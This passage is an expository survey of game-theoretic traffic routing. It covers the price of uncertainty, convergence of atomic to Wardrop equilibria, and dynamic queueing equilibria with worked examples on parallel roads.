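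Suppose A and B start on the back roads. A will move to the main road if the adversary can make its 20 minutes look no longer than the back roads' 16. The adversary can shorten one time and lengthen the other, so this requires $(1+\varepsilon)^2\ge 20/16$, or ε of at least 11.8%. B's trip on the back roads then takes 26 minutes, so B follows A. Getting either driver to leave the main road again requires $(1+\varepsilon)^2\ge 26/20$, or ε of at least 14.0%. If ε is between these two values, the drivers can move from the fast equilibrium to the slow one but not back. Below 11.8%, fluctuations cannot move them out of either equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues note that every game has such a threshold.

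In large games, the threshold can be very low, and small fluctuations can add up. In one example, drivers in a long row each choose between a north and a south route that are otherwise equal. Neighbours delay each other at a junction if they choose differently. The delay is one second at the first junction and grows by 1% from each junction to the next. At first, only the first driver goes north, so the only delay is at the first junction. The second driver could avoid it by also going north, but would then be delayed by 1.01 seconds at the next junction. Fluctuations of 1% can make this switch look worthwhile. The third driver then faces the same choice, and if the switches continue down the row, the delay at the thousandth junction is almost six hours.

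Balcan and colleagues call games of this kind weighted consensus games, and prove that with $n$ players the price of uncertainty is at least $(1+\varepsilon)^n$. They obtain very different bounds for other games:

| Game | How players move | Size of ε | Price of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted consensus, $n$ players | Best response | Any | At least $(1+\varepsilon)^n$ |
| Set cover, $n$ players, $m$ sets | Any improving move | Up to order $1/(mn)$ | At most order $\log n$ |
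| Set cover, $n$ players | Best response | At least $2/\sqrt n$ | At least order $\varepsilon\sqrt n/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Routing, linear latencies, $m$ roads | Any improving move | Any | At least $1+2(2^{m/2}-1)\varepsilon/m$ |
| Congestion game, linear latencies | Best response in random order | Below 1/32 | At most 25 on average |

In a set cover game, each player joins one of several groups, and the members of each group split a fixed cost, so each member pays less as the group grows. The lower bound for these games therefore has little relevance to roads, where crowding increases travel time.

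The routing bound can be shown with one driver, who accepts any route that looks no slower than the current one. Suppose the trip has 20 stages, numbered from 0 to 19. At stage $i$, one road takes a minute and the other takes $1+2^i\varepsilon$ minutes. Each route corresponds to a binary number $b$, with one digit per stage, and takes $20+b\varepsilon$ minutes. The route for $b+1$ is only ε minutes slower, so the adversary can hide the difference by making a single road on the current route look slower. The adversary can therefore lead the driver through all the routes in order, from the fastest to the slowest. With ε = 0.1%, the trip grows from 20 minutes to almost 18 hours. A driver who always chose the route that looked fastest would stay close to the true fastest time.

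The last bound in the table is the most reassuring for traffic. It applies when latencies are linear with nonnegative coefficients, which rules out junctions like those in the row, where a car alone has no delay but two cars do. Balcan and colleagues show that the expected social cost is then at most $5\beta$ times the starting cost, multiplied by a factor for the gap between potential and social cost. For linear latencies, $\beta$ is 2.5 and the potential is between half the social cost and all of it, so that factor is 2 and the total is 25. A bound of 25 times the starting cost is too loose for a forecast, but it does not grow with the number of drivers or the length of time.

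### Why the two results are compatible

Vanishing noise keeps players at the lowest potential almost all the time, yet tiny fluctuations can move them far from it. These results differ partly because Blume fixes the game and lets the noise go to zero, while Balcan and colleagues fix ε and consider ever larger games. In the row of drivers, fluctuations below about 0.5% could never move the delay forward, no matter how long the row was.

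The delay reaches the end of the row only if about a thousand drivers switch in the right order. An adversary can arrange this, but independent mistakes rarely will. Weather and roadworks are not adversaries, but they can push many drivers in the same direction for weeks, which the logit rule does not allow for.

The two results also measure different things. The price of uncertainty depends on the worst state the players ever reach. Under the logit rule, they eventually reach every state, and stochastic stability only describes how much time they spend in each. The results even agree for drivers A and B, because random mistakes and fluctuations of 12% both favour the slow equilibrium.

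### Many small players

The two equilibria disappear if we replace A and B with two large groups of small drivers. Suppose each group has one unit of traffic. The main road takes ten minutes per unit, and a junction adds ten minutes per unit of traffic above one. If everyone is on the main road, trips take 20 minutes, and a small driver who switches to an empty back road needs slightly more than 16 minutes. If everyone is on the back roads, a driver who switches finds the main road almost empty. In the nonatomic limit, the only equilibrium has 80% of each group on the main road, and every trip takes 16 minutes.

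Cominetti and colleagues prove a general version of this convergence. They consider a sequence of atomic games on the same resources, with continuous, nondecreasing latencies, in which the largest player's weight goes to zero and the demand of each commodity converges. For any sequence of pure or mixed equilibria of these games, every limit point of the expected flows is a Wardrop equilibrium of the nonatomic game. If the latencies are strictly increasing, the loads converge to the unique Wardrop loads. Players may have different weights, so the theorem also covers games without pure equilibria.

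The main idea is that a small player hardly changes the latencies by switching. Suppose no player has weight above $w$, no route has more than $k$ roads, and no latency has slope above $M$. If a player uses route $P$ at a pure equilibrium, then for every alternative $Q$

$$\ell_P(f)\ \le\ \sum_{e\in Q}\ell_e(x_e+w)\ \le\ \ell_Q(f)+kMw.$$

The atomic equilibrium is therefore an additive $kMw$-equilibrium of the nonatomic game, and the earlier bounds on loads apply. With 10,000 equal drivers, routes of 50 roads, and roads that slow down by at most 20 minutes when they carry all the traffic, $kMw$ is six seconds. If the drivers also tolerate a loss of ε, the total margin is $\varepsilon+kMw$. So the flows still converge to Wardrop equilibria even if ε goes to zero more slowly than the finite-game threshold, which leaves the atomic equilibria inexact.

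When players randomise, the loads are random too. Because they choose independently, the variance of the load on any road is at most $\frac14\sum_i w_i^2\le\frac14 wr$, where $r$ is total demand, and it vanishes with $w$. If every latency has slope at least $c>0$, and slopes change at a rate of at most $L$, Cominetti and colleagues show that the random load $X_e$ and the Wardrop load $x_e$ satisfy

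$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[(X_e-x_e)^2\bigr]}\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{rw}}2+\sqrt{\frac{kr\,(2M+Lr/4)\,w}{c}}.$$

The first term comes from the random fluctuations. The second is the earlier square-root bound, with ε equal to $k(2M+Lr/4)w$. If 10,000 drivers each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads, each road's share of the drivers has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. At a pure equilibrium, the drivers split exactly equally. Mixed equilibria can therefore be much further from the Wardrop flow than pure ones.

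Total travel time also converges, so in the limit it is the same whichever equilibrium the players reach. In the version of Braess's network with one-hour roads, the equilibrium with the lowest total travel time matches the optimum for two drivers, but exceeds it by 27% for ten and 33% for a hundred. The equilibrium with the highest total travel time exceeds the optimum by a third in all three cases.

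A large player, such as a haulage firm, may also be able to split its traffic across several routes. The firm takes into account that each of its lorries slows down the others. If it has $x_{i,e}$ units on road $e$, adding a little more increases its total travel time by $\ell_e(x_e)+x_{i,e}\ell_e'(x_e)$ per unit added. The second term vanishes as firms get smaller, which leaves Wardrop's condition. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018) proves this convergence for parallel roads, with explicit error bounds, even when players have different preferences and constraints.

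### Drivers who may stay at home

Cominetti and colleagues also study a second limit, in which each driver keeps a weight of one but travels only with a small probability. As the number of drivers grows and these probabilities shrink, expected demand converges. The loads do not settle down to constants. They converge to Poisson random variables, whose means are the loads at a Wardrop equilibrium of a different nonatomic game, with latencies

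$$\check\ell_e(x)=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell_e(1+X)\bigr],\qquad X\sim\text{Poisson}(x).$$

The 1 represents the driver's own car, which doesn't become negligible in this limit. The theorem requires latencies that do not grow too fast. Polynomials and ordinary exponentials satisfy this condition.

The two limits can predict opposite behaviour on the same Braess network. When weights shrink, everyone takes the shortcut. With random participation, a variable road has latency $1+x$ in the limiting game instead of $x$. The shortcut route uses two variable roads, so it is always slower than a route with one variable and one constant road. Drivers therefore split evenly between the two routes that avoid the shortcut.

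Random participation fits some traffic data better. Cominetti and colleagues show two years of Thursday-morning counts from a road in Dublin, which varied from week to week roughly as in a Poisson distribution. On busy roads, the two limits are closer together. For linear latencies, $\check\ell_e(x)$ is $\ell_e(x+1)$, the latency with one more car. If a road carries 1,000 cars on average, one more hardly changes the latency, and the standard deviation of the load is about 32 cars, or 3%.

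## How are equilibria defined when traffic and queues change over time?

The length of a queue at half past eight depends on how many cars have arrived since eight. Static models leave this out by keeping demand constant and placing the traffic on a route on all of its roads at once. Koch and Skutella point out in *Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy for Flows Over Time* that real flows vary over time and need time to get from one road to the next.

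A better latency function would not solve the problem, because the delay on a road with a queue is not a function of the flow. Cars leave the road at the same rate whether the wait is one minute or ten. Making the delay depend on the rate at which cars enter would cause overtaking, as Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2021) note in *Continuity, Uniqueness and Long-Term Behavior of Nash Flows Over Time*. If that rate suddenly drops, the cars that enter just after the drop have a shorter trip and pass the cars in front of them.

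The economist William Vickrey avoided both problems in 1969 by making the delay depend on the length of the queue. He studied a single bottleneck and let commuters choose when to travel. According to Small's *The Bottleneck Model*, researchers have since developed his model for practical network planning. The version below covers a whole network, but drivers choose only their routes.

### The deterministic queueing model

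All traffic has the same origin $s$ and destination $t$, and enters at a constant rate $u_0$ from time 0 on. Each road $e$ has a transit time $\tau_e$, which is how long it takes to drive, and a capacity $\nu_e$, which is the most traffic it can let through per minute. If traffic arrives faster than that, the excess waits in a queue at the start of the road. When traffic reaches the road at rate $f_e(\xi)$ at time $\xi$, the queue $z_e$ changes at the rate

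$$\dot z_e(\xi)=\begin{cases} f_e(\xi)-\nu_e & \text{if } z_e(\xi)>0,\\ \max\{f_e(\xi)-\nu_e,\,0\} & \text{if } z_e(\xi)=0.\end{cases}$$

A driver who reaches the road at time $\xi$ waits $z_e(\xi)/\nu_e$ and then drives for $\tau_e$, so the driver gets to the far end at

$$T_e(\xi)=\xi+\frac{z_e(\xi)}{\nu_e}+\tau_e.$$

Cars leave a queue in the order they joined it. The queue takes up no space, so it can grow without limit and never blocks the junction behind it.

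### Earliest arrival labels

The earliest arrival label $\ell_v(\theta)$ is the earliest time at which a driver who enters at time $\theta$ could reach junction $v$. At the origin it is $\theta$. For any other junction $w$, one takes the best of the roads leading into it:

$$\ell_s(\theta)=\theta,\qquad \ell_w(\theta)=\min_{e=vw}T_e\bigl(\ell_v(\theta)\bigr)=\min_{e=vw}\left(\ell_v(\theta)+\frac{z_e(\ell_v(\theta))}{\nu_e}+\tau_e\right).$$

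This formula uses the queue at time $\ell_v(\theta)$, when the driver reaches the road, not at time $\theta$, when the driver sets off.

A dynamic equilibrium is a flow in which every driver reaches every junction on their route as early as possible, given when they entered and the queues in the network. Koch and Skutella show that this is equivalent to nobody being able to overtake a driver who entered earlier. A driver's choice therefore affects only those who enter later, so the equilibrium can be worked out forwards in time.

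*Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Olver, 2021) includes a small network that shows how much the choice of queue matters. In a version with specific numbers, 12 cars enter per minute. They can either take a direct road, which takes ten minutes and has a capacity of 4 cars a minute, or cross a bridge with a capacity of 9. After the bridge, they can take either a short road with a capacity of 4 or a ten-minute road with a capacity of 12. The bridge and the short road take no time to drive, so at first everyone uses them.

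After five minutes, 15 cars are waiting at the bridge and 25 at the short road. A driver who joins the bridge queue then will spend 1 minute 40 seconds there, while the second queue grows to about 33 cars. The trip will take ten minutes, as long as the direct road, so at equilibrium drivers start using the direct road at that moment. A driver who added up the waits at the current queues would get just under eight minutes and think the direct road was two minutes slower.

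Commuters who have often taken the short road can anticipate such a queue because they know how long the wait there usually is. Olver and colleagues describe the equilibrium as one in which drivers are satisfied with their choices in hindsight. Other researchers study "instantaneous" equilibria, in which drivers choose routes based on the current queues and can change their route on the way. This definition may describe a driver using a navigation app on an unfamiliar road better than it describes a commuter.

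### Four parallel roads

Suppose four parallel roads lead from a suburb to the city centre. They take 3, 5, 7 and 9 minutes to drive, and each can carry one unit of traffic per minute, where a unit is, say, 30 cars. Three units enter per minute.

At first everyone takes the 3-minute road. Three units join it each minute and one gets through, so the wait grows by two minutes every minute. At time 1, the wait is two minutes and the trip takes five minutes, the same as on the second road.

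From then on drivers use both roads, and the two trips have to stay equally long. Each road therefore gets 1.5 units per minute, and each wait grows by half a minute per minute. At time 5, the waits are four minutes and two minutes, the trip takes seven minutes, and the third road comes into use. Each of the three roads then gets one unit per minute, which is its capacity. The queues stop growing, so the trip stays at seven minutes and nobody ever uses the 9-minute road.

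| Time of departure | Roads in use | Traffic per minute on each | Journey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3-minute | 3 | rises from 3 to 5 minutes |
| 1 to 5 | 3- and 5-minute | 1.5 | rises from 5 to 7 minutes |
| 5 onwards | 3-, 5- and 7-minute | 1 | 7 minutes |

If the drivers had split equally among the three roads from the start, there would have been no queues, and the average trip would have taken five minutes. At equilibrium every trip takes seven minutes, because queues on the two faster roads make them as slow as the third.

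### Thin flows and phases

In a larger network, one has to calculate how drivers will split. Koch and Skutella found that the split at each moment solves a static flow problem, and they called the solution a thin flow.

Let $x'_e$ be the rate at which drivers who set off at time $\theta$ choose road $e$, and let $\ell'_v$ be the rate at which the label of $v$ grows. If $\ell'_t=3$, drivers who leave a minute apart arrive three minutes apart. A road with a queue lets through $\nu_e$ per minute, so one minute's worth of departures needs $x'_e/\nu_e$ minutes to get through it. On a road without a queue, drivers also can't leave closer together than they came. For a road from $v$ to $w$ this gives

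$$\rho_e=\begin{cases} x'_e/\nu_e & \text{if } e \text{ has a queue},\\ \max\{\ell'_v,\;x'_e/\nu_e\} & \text{if it has none}.\end{cases}$$

Call a road active if it is on a quickest way to the junction at its end. A thin flow sends $u_0$ from $s$ to $t$ along active roads and satisfies

$$\ell'_s=1,\qquad \ell'_w=\min_{e=vw\text{ active}}\rho_e,\qquad \ell'_w=\rho_e\ \text{ whenever } x'_e>0.$$

The last condition resembles Wardrop's because drivers use only those active roads into a junction that have the smallest $\rho_e$. On the four parallel roads, $\ell'_t$ is 3 while drivers use one road, $3/2$ while they use two, and 1 while they use three.

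Cominetti, Correa and Larré (2014), in *Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queueing Networks*, proved that these conditions always have a solution. There may be several flows $x'$, but the label rates $\ell'$ are the same for all of them. To construct an equilibrium, one solves the thin flow for the current state, lets the labels grow at these rates until a queue runs out or a new road becomes active, and then solves again. Each stretch between two such changes is a phase, and within a phase every queueing time changes at a constant rate. Kaiser (2020), in *Computation of Dynamic Equilibria in Series-Parallel Networks*, found a fast algorithm for computing a single thin flow on series-parallel networks. Whether one exists for general networks was still open at the time.

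The equilibrium can also be described as a path through the space of labels, where each point gives the labels of all junctions. The current point determines how the path continues, because the thin flow depends only on which roads are active and which have queues. Road $e=vw$ is active if $\ell_w-\ell_v\ge\tau_e$, and its queueing time is $\max\{\ell_w-\ell_v-\tau_e,0\}$. The flat boundaries $\ell_w-\ell_v=\tau_e$ therefore divide the space into regions, and the path has a single fixed direction in each region. These directions form a piecewise-constant vector field.

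With four parallel roads there are only two labels, the departure time and the arrival time. The boundaries are the lines on which the journey takes 3, 5, 7 or 9 minutes. The journey time grows by two minutes per minute between the first two lines, grows by half a minute per minute between the next two, and doesn't change between 7 and 9. Above 9, all four roads are in use and their joint capacity is larger than the inflow, so the journey time falls by 15 seconds per minute. A journey time that starts below 7 minutes therefore rises to 7, and one that starts above 9 falls to 9. One that starts in between stays the same. For example, if the three faster roads initially had queueing times of 5, 3 and 1 minutes, every trip would always take eight minutes.

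### Steady state

Cominetti, Correa and Olver call an equilibrium steady once all its queues have stopped changing. They prove that this happens in finite time if the inflow is at most the network's capacity, which is the smallest total capacity of any set of roads that separates the origin from the destination.

The result is not obvious, because traffic can bunch up inside a network. In the example with the bridge, the journey time rises to 11 minutes for drivers who leave at minute 7 and then falls back to 10. As the queues at the bridge and the direct road shrink, 13 cars reach the destination each minute, although only 12 enter the network. Cominetti, Correa and Olver link such networks in a row to produce bursts many times larger than the inflow. Before their proof, nobody knew whether queues always stay bounded.

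The proof uses a potential that never decreases as the equilibrium unfolds:

$$\Phi(\theta)=u_0\bigl(\ell_t(\theta)-\theta\bigr)-\sum_{e=vw}z_e(\ell_v(\theta)).$$

This quantity is the inflow times the journey time, minus the sum of all the queues, each measured when a driver who leaves at time $\theta$ would reach it. On the four parallel roads, it is $3\cdot3=9$ at time 0, $3\cdot5-2=13$ at time 1 and $3\cdot7-6=15$ at time 5, and then stays at 15. In the network with the bridge, it rises from 79 to 80 while the journey time falls from 11 minutes to 10. Cominetti, Correa and Olver tried more natural quantities, such as total delay and time spent queueing, and found that all of them can decrease as well as increase.

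Until the equilibrium is steady, $\Phi$ grows at one of finitely many positive rates, since there are only finitely many combinations of active roads and queues. It therefore suffices to show that $\Phi$ has an upper limit. That limit comes from a linear program, which looks for the static flow $y$ with the least driving time within the capacities:

$$\min \sum_e\tau_e y_e\quad\text{where } y \text{ sends } u_0 \text{ from } s \text{ to } t \text{ and } 0\le y_e\le\nu_e.$$

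For the four roads the minimum is $3+5+7=15$. The traffic in a steady state is an optimal solution to this program, so drivers use the same roads that a planner minimising driving time would choose, although they also have to queue.

The possible queues solve the dual program. If the trip takes $d$ minutes, the dual for the four roads is to maximise $3d-\sum_e\max\{d-\tau_e,0\}$. Every $d$ from 7 to 9 gives 15, and these are exactly the journey times that stay constant. Such ties are rare. With an inflow of 2.9 the only solution is 7, and with 3.1 it is 9. A planner can calculate the steady state without working through the phases if the solution is unique, but otherwise the outcome depends on what happened before.

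Traffic can take a long time to reach a steady state. Suppose a road can carry 99% of the inflow, and a bypass with plenty of room takes ten minutes longer. The wait on the first road grows by one minute every 99 minutes, so drivers start using the bypass after 16.5 hours, long after any rush hour has ended. The equilibrium can also go through many phases before it reaches a steady state. For any number $d$, Cominetti, Correa and Olver construct a network with fewer than $(10d)^2$ roads whose equilibrium has at least $2^d$ phases.

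Olver and colleagues removed the condition on the inflow. If more traffic enters than the network can carry, some queues must grow forever, but after a finite time every queue changes at a constant rate. They also call this a steady state. With an inflow of 5 on the four roads, drivers end up using all of them equally, and the journey time grows by 15 seconds per minute. The obvious generalisation of the potential can decrease in such cases, so they had to build a more complicated one. *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* (Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch, 2026) shows that when there are tolls, however, an equilibrium may approach a steady state without ever reaching it.

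### Uniqueness

As in static games, the routes in an equilibrium need not be unique, so one can only hope that the journey times are.

Cominetti, Correa and Larré had shown this for equilibria whose flow rates are continuous from the right, meaning that they don't jump immediately after any given moment. Without this assumption, a path could spiral outwards from a point, passing through infinitely many ever-longer phases in the first second. Many paths would then lead out of the same point, so the current state of the roads would not determine what happens next.

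Olver and colleagues proved that such spirals never occur. They consider a small neighbourhood of the starting point, where only the boundaries through that point matter. The regions there are cones, so enlarging or shrinking a path around the point gives another possible path. They then apply their steady-state theorem to a modified network in which the existing queues can never run out, which implies that every path near the point eventually takes the same direction.

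Suppose a path starting at distance 1 from the point takes this direction within $T$ minutes. If we scale distance and time down by a factor of 1,000, a path starting at distance 0.001 does so within $0.001\,T$ minutes. This time shrinks to zero with the starting distance, so a path starting at the point itself must go straight in this direction immediately, and there is only one such path.

The proof does not rule out inward spirals, in which phases get shorter and shorter as they approach some moment, so Olver and colleagues left open whether the number of phases is always finite.

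### Continuity

The same argument shows that paths that start close together stay close for a while, and Olver and colleagues prove that they stay close forever. For every $\eta>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that, if two equilibria start with labels within $\delta$ of each other, their labels stay within $\eta$ at all later times. This proof also uses the steady-state theorem, which implies that both equilibria are steady after some common time. From then on their labels grow at the same rates, so the gap between them stays fixed.

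Small changes in transit times also have small effects at all times. If the third of the four roads takes 7.1 minutes instead of 7, it comes into use at time 5.2, and the journey time settles at 7.1 minutes.

For changes in capacity or inflow, Olver and colleagues prove continuity only up to any fixed time. The four-road example shows why. With an inflow of 3.1 instead of 3, the three faster roads can't carry all the traffic, and the journey time grows by two seconds per minute. It stops growing after a little over an hour, when it reaches nine minutes and the excess traffic starts using the fourth road. With an inflow of 3.01, this takes about ten hours. At any given time, the difference from the original equilibrium vanishes as the extra inflow goes to zero, but any extra inflow eventually makes the trip two minutes longer. Continuity up to a fixed time may be enough for a planner interested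 in a two-hour rush hour.

### One disturbance and many

A disturbance can also happen while traffic is on the road. Suppose a breakdown on the 3-minute road lowers its capacity by 10% between minutes 10 and 12. Olver and colleagues assume that drivers know about such a change when they set off, and caution that this is not meant to describe unpredictable day-to-day variation. The equilibrium is the same as before up to the first driver the breakdown affects. From that driver on, one can treat the current labels as a new starting point and apply the continuity theorem.

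The first drivers affected leave at minute 6, because they reach the front of the four-minute queue at minute 10. Six fewer cars get through during the two minutes of reduced capacity. Later drivers spread out across the three roads so that the trips stay equally long, which leaves two more cars in each queue and makes each trip four seconds longer.

It also stays four seconds longer, because the three roads are running at exactly their capacity and never work off the six extra cars. This is consistent with continuity, which requires a small disturbance to have a small effect but allows that effect to last. With an inflow of 2.9, the roads would have some spare capacity and would clear the extra cars within a few minutes.

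A second breakdown of the same kind adds another four seconds. After 30, the trip takes nine minutes instead of seven. If each breakdown is half as severe, it takes 60 breakdowns to cause the same delay.

The continuity theorem covers any fixed number of disturbances. We choose the largest acceptable final error, work out how small the error must be before the last disturbance, and continue backwards to the first. On the four roads, if $n$ equal breakdowns may add at most $\eta$ minutes in total, each may add at most $\eta/n$. This limit is positive for every $n$ but goes to zero as $n$ grows, so no fixed size of breakdown is small enough for an endless series.

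A convergence theorem for ε-equilibria has to rule out such a build-up for drivers' imprecise choices, which change neither the inflow nor the capacities.

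## Do epsilon-equilibria converge when queues change over time?

In the deterministic queueing model, ε-equilibria converge to the exact equilibrium if all traffic has the same origin and destination and enters at a constant rate. Olver and colleagues presented the proof at the FOCS conference in 2023 and published it in the *Journal of the ACM* in May 2026. Their continuity theorem had not settled the question, because drivers who accept routes slightly slower than the fastest can disturb the traffic at every moment, not just a finite number of times.

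### Drivers who switch late

The four parallel roads from the previous section take 3, 5, 7 and 9 minutes without queues. Each can carry one unit of traffic per minute, and three units enter per minute. Suppose drivers now keep choosing the 3-minute road until it is ε minutes slower than the 5-minute road, where ε is less than one.

Everyone takes the first road until time $1+\varepsilon/2$, when the wait there is $2+\varepsilon$ minutes. From then on, half the drivers take the first road and half take the second. Both waits grow by half a minute per minute, so the first road stays ε minutes slower than the second. At time $5+\varepsilon/2$, the wait on the second road reaches two minutes, which makes the empty third road equally fast. After that, each road gets one unit per minute, and the waits stay at $4+\varepsilon$, 2 and 0 minutes.

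With ε = 0.4 (24 seconds), the two cases compare as follows:

| Time of departure | Waits, exact equilibrium | Waits, late switching | Fastest trip, exact | Fastest trip, late switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 2.1, 0.1, 0 | 2.4, 0, 0 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 4.3, 1.9, 0 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 5.2 onwards | 4, 2, 0 | 4.4, 2, 0 | 7 | 7 |

Drivers on the first road keep losing 24 seconds per trip, but the loss never grows. The fastest trip takes at most $\varepsilon/4$ less time than at the exact equilibrium, and eventually takes the same time.

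The earliest arrival labels determine the queues at an exact equilibrium, but the last row also shows that they do not at an ε-equilibrium. The fastest trip takes seven minutes in both cases, but the queue on the first road is longer if drivers switch late.

In the previous section, 30 short breakdowns raised the journey time on these roads from seven minutes to nine. Drivers can't cause the same drift by choosing badly, whether they switch late or err in some other way, even if they coordinate. The sum of the waits on the first three roads can grow only while at least one of them has no queue, because otherwise they let through three units per minute, as much as enters. But if one of them has no queue, the fastest trip takes at most seven minutes. Nobody then accepts a trip of more than $7+\varepsilon$, so the three waits are at most $4+\varepsilon$, $2+\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Their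 sum therefore never exceeds $6+3\varepsilon$.

If the fastest trip takes $d$ minutes, the three waits are at least $d-3$, $d-5$ and $d-7$, which add up to $3d-15$. The total wait is at most $6+3\varepsilon$, so $d$ is at most $7+\varepsilon$. While $d$ is below $7-\varepsilon$, nobody takes the third road, and the total wait grows by at least a minute per minute. If $\varepsilon$ is less than one, the total never falls, so $d$ is below $7-\varepsilon$ for less than nine minutes altogether.

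Imprecise drivers can waste a road's capacity only by leaving the road without a queue, whereas a breakdown can waste it even when there is a queue. A road without a queue soon becomes so attractive that even imprecise drivers choose it.

### Late at a junction but nearly on time at the end

In a larger network, drivers can also be late at junctions along the way. Let driver $a$ enter the network at time $\theta_a$ and leave junction $v$ at time $d_v(a)$. For the destination $t$, $d_t(a)$ is the time at which the driver finishes the trip. The earliest arrival label $\ell_v(\theta)$ is defined as before, using the queues that the drivers' actual choices produce. An additive ε-equilibrium is then a state in which

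$$d_t(a)\le \ell_t(\theta_a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every driver } a,$$

so that everyone finishes at most ε minutes later than the fastest route would have allowed.

This condition doesn't limit how late a driver is at a junction in the middle of the route. Suppose the last road before the destination can let through ten cars per minute, and a burst of traffic has left 100 cars queueing there at 8:00, with one more car joining each minute after that. A driver who joins at 8:00 waits ten minutes and gets through at 8:10. A driver who joins at 8:05 finds 55 cars, waits five and a half minutes, and gets through at 8:10:30. The second driver reaches the junction five minutes later but gets through only half a minute later, because only five cars joined in between and the road clears five cars in half a minute.

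Olver and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. In a strict δ-equilibrium,

$$d_v(a)\le \ell_v(\theta_a)+\delta\quad\text{for every driver } a \text{ and every junction } v \text{ on the route of } a.$$

The second driver above can be part of an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.5, but any strict δ-equilibrium that includes this driver must have δ ≥ 5. The proof needs the stronger condition because the queue on each road depends on when drivers reach that road, not on when they finish.

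The definition also lets drivers wait at a junction before they continue. This will make it possible to treat whole vehicles or packets as groups of infinitesimal drivers, although waiting seems pointless for cars.

### The convergence theorem

Let $\ell^*$ be the labels of the exact equilibrium that starts with an empty network. The theorem states that for every $\eta>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that the labels $\ell$ of every strict δ-equilibrium that also starts with an empty network satisfy

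$$|\ell_v(\theta)-\ell^*_v(\theta)|\le\eta\quad\text{for all junctions } v \text{ and all times } \theta\ge 0.$$

The same δ guarantees the bound for every strict δ-equilibrium, for as long as traffic keeps entering.

The theorem is about arrival times, but it implies that the waits converge too. At the exact equilibrium, the wait on road $e=vw$ is $\max\{\ell^*_w-\ell^*_v-\tau_e,\,0\}$. In a strict δ-equilibrium, the wait is at least $\max\{\ell_w-\ell_v-\tau_e,\,0\}$, since otherwise a driver could reach $w$ before the earliest arrival time there. The wait exceeds this bound by at most δ, because the last driver in the queue reaches $w$ at most δ late. The waits in the two flows therefore differ by at most $2\eta+\delta$. On the four roads with late switching, the extra wait of ε on the first road is a difference of this kind.

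The routes themselves need not converge, because even the exact equilibrium doesn't always determine them.

### From ε-equilibria to strict δ-equilibria

To apply the theorem to ε-equilibria, Olver and colleagues prove that every ε-equilibrium is a strict δ-equilibrium, where δ is at most a constant times ε. The constant depends on the network. In the example with 100 cars, the constant must be at least 10, so no single constant works for all networks.

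The first step limits overtaking. If a driver $a$ passes through a junction $v$, anyone who enters the network after $a$ but could reach $v$ before $a$ leaves $v$ could follow $a$'s route from there and finish no later than $a$. In an ε-equilibrium, these drivers therefore finish at most ε after $a$ does, and hence at most $2\varepsilon$ after $\ell_t(\theta_a)$. They can't finish before $\ell_t(\theta_a)$, since they entered later than $a$. So they all finish within the same interval of $2\varepsilon$ minutes.

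Let $\nu_\Sigma$ be the sum of all road capacities and the inflow rate $u_0$. At most $2\varepsilon\nu_\Sigma$ units of traffic can reach the destination in $2\varepsilon$ minutes. Another $\varepsilon\nu_\Sigma$ may have arrived just before and waited there, which the model allows. So at most $3\varepsilon\nu_\Sigma$ units could overtake $a$ at $v$.

The second step shows that labels can't rise too quickly. Take the fastest route to $v$ for a driver who enters at time $\theta$, and let a second driver follow the same route $h$ minutes later. The second driver may meet longer queues, but only because of traffic that entered between the two or traffic that the first driver would have overtaken. The first amount is $u_0h$ and the second is at most $3\varepsilon\nu_\Sigma$. Adding up the extra waits along the route gives

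$$\ell_v(\theta+h)-\ell_v(\theta)\le\hat\kappa\,\bigl(h+3\nu_\Sigma\,\varepsilon\bigr),\qquad \hat\kappa=n\max\Bigl\{1,\frac{u_0}{\nu_{\min}}\Bigr\},$$

where $n$ is the number of junctions, counting the origin and destination, and $\nu_{\min}$ is the smallest road capacity. The formula assumes units of traffic in which $u_0$ is at least 1.

Without the term in ε, this would be ordinary Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. The term is needed because labels can jump. Suppose drivers on the four roads wait at the origin for up to ten seconds and then all join the first road. Half a unit of traffic joins the queue at once, so the wait jumps by half a minute. An ε-equilibrium allows this if drivers tolerate a loss of half a minute.

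Now combine the two steps. During the $3\varepsilon\nu_\Sigma/u_0$ minutes after driver $a$ enters, $3\varepsilon\nu_\Sigma$ units of traffic follow. If $a$ left $v$ later than the earliest time at which the last of these could get there, too much traffic could overtake. The lateness of $a$ at $v$ is therefore at most the amount by which the label of $v$ can rise in this time, which gives

$$\delta=3\hat\kappa\nu_\Sigma\Bigl(1+\frac1{u_0}\Bigr)\varepsilon.$$

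On the four roads, $n=2$, $u_0=3$ and every capacity is 1, so $\hat\kappa=6$, $\nu_\Sigma=7$ and the formula gives $\delta=168\,\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of one minute, this would allow drivers to be almost three hours late. But when drivers switch late, nobody waits at the origin, and the only other junction is the destination, so $\delta=\varepsilon$ is enough. The larger constant doesn't affect convergence, because $168\,\varepsilon$ also goes to zero, but it is too large to be useful for a forecast.

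### Ignoring distant boundaries

The proof of the convergence theorem again treats an equilibrium as a path through the space of labels. For each road, a flat boundary, or hyperplane, divides this space into a side where nobody uses the road and a side where the road has a queue.

A strict δ-equilibrium can move in the wrong direction near a boundary. With late switching, the fastest trip stayed at five minutes between times 1 and $1+\varepsilon/2$, whereas at the exact equilibrium it grew by half a minute per minute. As ε shrinks, the error in the direction lasts for less time but stays the same size. The standard estimates for perturbed differential equations do not apply here, because they require the direction to change gradually from point to point, and at a boundary it can jump.

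But one can ignore a boundary when the labels stay far from it. If they stay well on the unused side, one can leave the road out, and if they stay well on the other side, one can treat the road as if its queue could never run out. In the example with four roads, while the fastest trip takes between four and six minutes, the first road always has a queue and nobody uses the third or fourth, so only the boundary at five minutes matters.

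Olver and colleagues therefore use induction on the number of boundaries. They assume that strict δ-equilibria stay close to exact ones in every reduced network with fewer boundaries, and prove it for networks with one more. The original network has one boundary per road. The induction starts from networks with no boundaries, where the exact equilibrium moves in the same direction forever.

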